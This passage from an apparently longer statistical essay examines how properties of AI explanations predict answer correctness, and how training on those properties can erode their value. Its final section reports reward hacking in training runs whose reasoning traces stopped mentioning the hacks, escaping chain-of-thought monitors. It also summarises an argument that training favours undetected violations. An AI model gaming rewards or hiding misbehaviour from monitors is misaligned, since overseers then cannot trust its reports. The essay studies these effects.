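Here *s* is the difference in the share of correct answers between explanations that display expertise and those that don't, and *b₂* is the same difference among equally grounded explanations. *b₁* is the difference between grounded and ungrounded explanations with the same expertise mark, and *d* is how much more common grounding is among explanations that display expertise. In the example, *b₂* is 0, *b₁* is 0.417 and *d* is 0.776, so *s* is 0.323, which is the whole gap between 72.5 and 40.2 per cent.

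Real properties seldom copy each other so exactly. More often, each is a noisy reading of the same thing, and a second reading helps a little by averaging out the noise. Suppose that *k* properties each have an AUROC of 0.70, that their scores follow bell curves, and that any two have a correlation of *r* among answers of the same correctness. If *d* now stands for the distance between the average scores of right and wrong answers, in standard deviations, the best combination has a distance *D* given by

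*D*² = *kd*² ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

| Correlation between properties | AUROC of two combined | AUROC of eight combined |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Eight closely correlated properties therefore provide less information than two unrelated ones. In the tournament, GPT-4o rated question understanding, grounding, displayed expertise and coherence. If all four ratings partly reflect whether GPT-4o agreed with the answer, they amount to little more than one finding.

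### Properties that matter only together

Testing one property at a time can also miss a property that matters. In this invented example, a model gives 400 answers, 100 for each combination of coherence and grounding:

| | Grounded | Ungrounded | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent | 90 right | 30 right | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Incoherent | 60 right | 60 right | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| All | 150 of 200 (75%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |

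Answers with coherent explanations are right as often as answers with incoherent ones, so coherence alone has an AUROC of 0.50. But among grounded explanations, accuracy is 90 per cent for coherent ones and 60 per cent for incoherent ones, while among ungrounded explanations it is 30 per cent for coherent ones and 60 per cent for incoherent ones. This statistical interaction has a plausible mechanism. Coherent reasoning leads to the right answer from sound evidence and to a wrong one from false evidence, but if the reasoning is incoherent, the answer may not depend on the stated evidence at all.

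The exact tie depends on the mix of explanations. If 160 of the 200 coherent explanations were grounded, 78 per cent of the 200 would come with right answers, and coherence would appear to predict right answers. If only 40 were grounded, the figure would be 42 per cent, and coherence would appear to predict wrong answers. Two benchmarks could therefore produce opposite results for coherence even if it worked the same way in both.

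Putting both properties into one regression doesn't solve this unless the regression also has a term for their product:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b₁g* + *b₂c* + *b₃gc*,

where *g* is 1 for a grounded explanation, *c* is 1 for a coherent one, and both are otherwise 0. Without the last term, the formula assumes that coherence has the same effect on the log-odds for every explanation, and *b₂* comes out as exactly zero. With it, *b₂* is −1.25 and *b₃* is 3.04. Coherence then divides the odds of a right answer by 3.5 when the explanation is ungrounded and multiplies them by 6 when it is grounded. The AUROC rises from 0.66, the value for grounding alone, to 0.73.

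The interaction term also changes the meaning of the other coefficients. Here *b₁* now describes how grounding relates to correctness only among incoherent explanations, so it is zero even though grounding is clearly informative overall.

Whether two factors interact can depend on the scale used to measure their effects, and the tournament data on players provide an example. In 998 decisions, a team's first guess was wrong but a correct AI answer was available. Gor and colleagues report how often teams failed to adopt the correct answer, split by the team's confidence and whether one AI teammate agreed with the wrong guess. The counts can be calculated from their percentages.

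| | An AI teammate agreed | No AI teammate agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Team confident | 17 of 21 (81%) | 13 of 157 (8%) |
| Team unsure | 3 of 10 (30%) | 6 of 810 (0.7%) |

The team's confidence made a difference of 51 percentage points when an AI teammate agreed and 7.5 points otherwise. The odds ratios were similar (10 and 12), so a logistic regression would need almost no interaction term.

The paper also states that explanation quality changes how stated confidence affects players' decisions to switch answers. Its evidence is that players switched appropriately more often when explanations cited specific clues, but this concerns explanations alone. Evidence that explanation quality and stated confidence interact would be a larger increase at one level of confidence than at another.

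### Measuring what a property adds

The gain from adding a property, or its incremental value, is the difference in AUROC between a regression with the property and one without it. To measure it, a researcher

1. chooses a baseline, such as the stated confidence that the reader already has;
2. fits one regression on the baseline and another on the baseline plus the new property;
3. tests both on the same held-out answers, with all answers to a question on the same side of the split;
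4. resamples the held-out questions to get an interval for the gain.

How much a property improves prediction depends on which properties the model already includes. In the example of 1,000 answers, adding displayed expertise raises the AUROC by 0.16 if the model has no other properties, but doesn't raise it if the model already includes grounding.

Few studies report this figure. Ye and Durrett came close when they added word overlap to a model that already used the answer probabilities, but they measured the gain in accuracy instead. Gor and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could check how much each of GPT-4o's ratings adds beyond stated confidence and the agent's identity.

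### What combining has achieved

He et al. combined visual fidelity, which measures whether an explanation matches the image, with contrastiveness, which measures whether it rules out the other answers. They used three fixed formulas and fitted no weights. The table shows the results averaged over three models and three benchmarks.

| Score | Mean for right answers minus mean for wrong ones | ECE |
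|---|---|---|
| Visual fidelity | 0.106 | 0.279 |
| Contrastiveness | 0.119 | 0.254 |
| Average of the two | 0.112 | 0.197 |
| Product of the two | 0.161 | 0.234 |
| Lower of the two | 0.149 | 0.233 |

The product of fidelity and contrastiveness had the largest gap between right and wrong answers. The product is high only when both properties are high. An explanation with a fidelity of 1 and a contrastiveness of 0.2 has a product of 0.2 but an average of 0.6.

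This comparison is biased against averaging, because the gap for an average of two scores always equals the average of their gaps and so can never exceed the larger one. Averaging would help by reducing the spread, since random errors in the two scores partly cancel out, but only a measure that accounts for spread, such as AUROC, would reflect that.

The average had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) overall, but on MMMU-Pro its ECE was 0.343, compared with 0.182 for the product. The models probably got fewer of these exam-style questions right, so the product's lower scores were closer to the true share of correct answers.

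Combining properties can also make predictions worse. On VizWiz, visual fidelity alone had a gap of 0.102, but the product of visual fidelity and contrastiveness had a gap of only 0.056, because contrastiveness was uninformative there and multiplying by it added noise. A regression fitted to VizWiz could have given contrastiveness almost no weight. A fixed formula can't adapt to the dataset, but it needs no marked answers and can't overfit. On the 400 invented answers, the AUROC is 0.73 for the regression with an interaction term, 0.66 for the product of coherence and grounding, and 0.62 for their average.

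Xiong and colleagues fitted a regression to a set of surface features: length, number of steps, sentence length, hedges, connectives such as "therefore", signs of backtracking such as "wait", share of digits, repeated three-word sequences and variety of vocabulary. They applied it to 500 reasoning traces per model and benchmark. The table gives the cross-validated AUROCs for three open models before any extra training.

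| | Mathematics (MathQA) | Medicine (MedQA) | Elementary science (OpenBookQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The features predicted correctness fairly well in mathematics and barely at all elsewhere. A model that miscalculates may backtrack or repeat itself, but it can state a false medical fact with similar wording and at the same length as a true one. The regression pooled all the questions, so its success in mathematics may partly come from detecting harder problems.

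The paper reports no AUROC for any single feature, so the gain from combining features is unknown. If length alone reached an AUROC of 0.80 for Ministral's mathematics traces, the other features would have added almost nothing.

### When one property at a time is enough

Single-property tests give results that are easier to interpret. Readers need no statistical training to understand a statement such as "answers with grounded explanations were right 75 per cent of the time, and the others 33 per cent". A coefficient from a regression on 57 properties depends on the other 56 properties included, and can change sign when a researcher removes one of them.

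They also need much less data. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten cases of the rarer outcome per coefficient. The tournament's 3,720 AI answers included roughly 1,500 wrong ones, enough for all 57 properties but not for the 1,596 possible interactions between pairs of them. The 90 cases of players selecting an explanation would support about four coefficients. With so few cases, testing the properties separately was a reasonable choice, even if the stated reason was wrong.

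A single-property test is the right test for a reader who can judge only one property. If that property is displayed expertise, the relevant figure is its AUROC of 0.66, whatever the source of that predictive power.

Single-property tests work well as a first screening. Researchers can then enter the properties that pass into a joint regression and test it on new answers. But screening by AUROC would discard coherence in the 400-answer example, so researchers also need to keep any property they have a specific reason to expect will interact with another, however weak it looks alone.

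### Rewarding confidence that the explanation supports

The main purpose of the study by Xiong and colleagues was to train models whose confidence matches the quality of their explanations. An AI judge without the answer key rated each explanation on eight criteria, and a formula combined the ratings into a support score *Q* between 0 and 1:

| Criterion | Weight in *Q* |
|---|---|
| Valid format | *Q* is 0 without it |
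| Understanding of the task | 0.15 |
| Grounding in evidence | 0.225 |
| Coherence of the inferences | 0.15 |
| Connection to the chosen answer | 0.1875 |
| Structure | 0.0375 |
| Two criteria specific to the subject | 0.125 each |

In mathematics, the subject-specific criteria were setting up the quantities correctly and computing correctly. The researchers chose the formula's weights themselves instead of fitting them to correctness. The formula also subtracts a penalty for severe failures. Without that penalty, an explanation with no grounding but full marks elsewhere would still score 0.775.

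The reward combines *Q* with correctness *A* (1 or 0) and the model's internal probability *C* for its answer. An alignment score *T* is high when support and confidence are both high and close together:

*T* = 0.6*Q* + 0.4*C* − 0.6 max(*C* − *Q*, 0) − 0.4 max(*Q* − *C*, 0),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. The reward is then

*R* = *A*(1 + 0.2*T*) − 0.2(1 − *A*)*C* − 0.1 max(*C* − *Q*, 0).

| Answer | Confidence | Support | Reward |
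|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.19 |
| Right | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.04 |
| Wrong | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.19 |
| Wrong | 0.95 | 0.50 | −0.24 |
| Wrong | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.08 |

The reward depends mostly on correctness, and a wrong answer is penalized less when the model is less confident. At high confidence, the penalty is also smaller when the explanation scores higher on support. The model attempts each question eight times, and training reinforces the attempts with above-average rewards. When all eight are wrong, their rewards differ only because of confidence and support, so training can teach the model to write better-looking explanations for wrong answers.

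The method gave higher accuracy than training on correctness alone in five of nine combinations of model and benchmark. It also raised average support above that of the untuned models in all nine, as scored by a judge not used in training.

The surface features also predicted correctness slightly better after training with the new reward, with an average AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.61 before training and 0.59 after training on correctness alone. The clearest case was Qwen2.5 on mathematics, where the AUROC was 0.74 with the new reward, compared with 0.67 before training and 0.59 after training on correctness alone. With 500 answers per test, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.03, so most of the other differences could be chance.

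### How training can make a property uninformative

A property can stop predicting correctness once developers reward models for it, which is an example of Goodhart's law. Suppose a judge marks 80 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones as grounded, and developers then reward the model for getting that mark. If the model comes to get it for 98 per cent of right answers and 94 per cent of wrong ones, the average score rises but the mark's AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.52.

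The medical results for Gemma 2 in the study by Xiong and colleagues suggest something similar. After training, average support rose from 0.81 to 0.94, while accuracy rose only from 52 to 56 per cent. Since no explanation can score above 1, the explanations of wrong answers must have averaged at least 0.88 after training. The gap in average support between right and wrong answers was therefore at most about 0.12, whereas before training it could have been as large as 0.38. Two other judges gave lower scores, so the gap on their scores could be larger.

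Gemma's confidence hardly changed. The published calibration errors imply that it averaged about 99 per cent before training and 98 per cent after. But the average difference between confidence and support shrank from 0.18 to 0.06, mainly because the support scores rose while confidence stayed too high. A reader would then see better explanations for answers that were still wrong 44 per cent of the time.

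Google has described a case in which training pressure on a model's written reasoning made it less informative. A penalty for reward hacks, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to the reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Over a small training run outside any production model, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent, while words about hacking in the reasoning fell by 61 per cent. The share of hacks that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent (Google, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*).

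Assuming honest solutions never mention hacking, the AUROC of a mention as a sign of a hack fell from 0.94 to 0.82. The absence of a mention also became weaker evidence that a solution was honest. If hacks made up 10 per cent of solutions at the start and 12.6 per cent at the end, their share among solutions that didn't mention hacking rose from about 1 to 5 per cent. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in mentions. These results concern shortcuts and reasoning traces, so they don't show how quickly grounding or coherence would lose its predictive value in explanations written for users.

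OpenAI deliberately studied the problem in 2025. *CoT Monitoring* reports that adding a monitor of the model's reasoning to the reward improved behaviour when the training pressure was light. But penalising the reasoning can hide misbehaviour. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), cheating in OpenAI's experiment became less common but continued, while mentions of it disappeared from the reasoning.

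Training may favour motivated reasoning even when the reward does not depend on the reasoning text. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for this rather than a measurement. It analyses agents that earn rewards for completing a task and lose some when an imperfect monitor catches a violation. If violations increase net reward on average, training can favour reasoning that justifies them.

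Training on a property can also make it a better predictor of correctness, depending on what the training rewards. RLCR, the calibration method that Wang and colleagues tested, did this for stated confidence by penalising high confidence in wrong answers. A reward for grounding or coherence that ignores correctness does not penalise grounded or coherent explanations of wrong answers.

A direct test would measure the AUROC of an explanation score before and after training on that score, using held-out questions and a judge that took no part in the training. None of these studies reports such a test, but Xiong and colleagues already have the data for one, including support scores from three judges for untuned models, models trained on correctness alone and models trained with the support reward. They would only need to calculate how well those scores separate right from wrong answers for each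 group of models.
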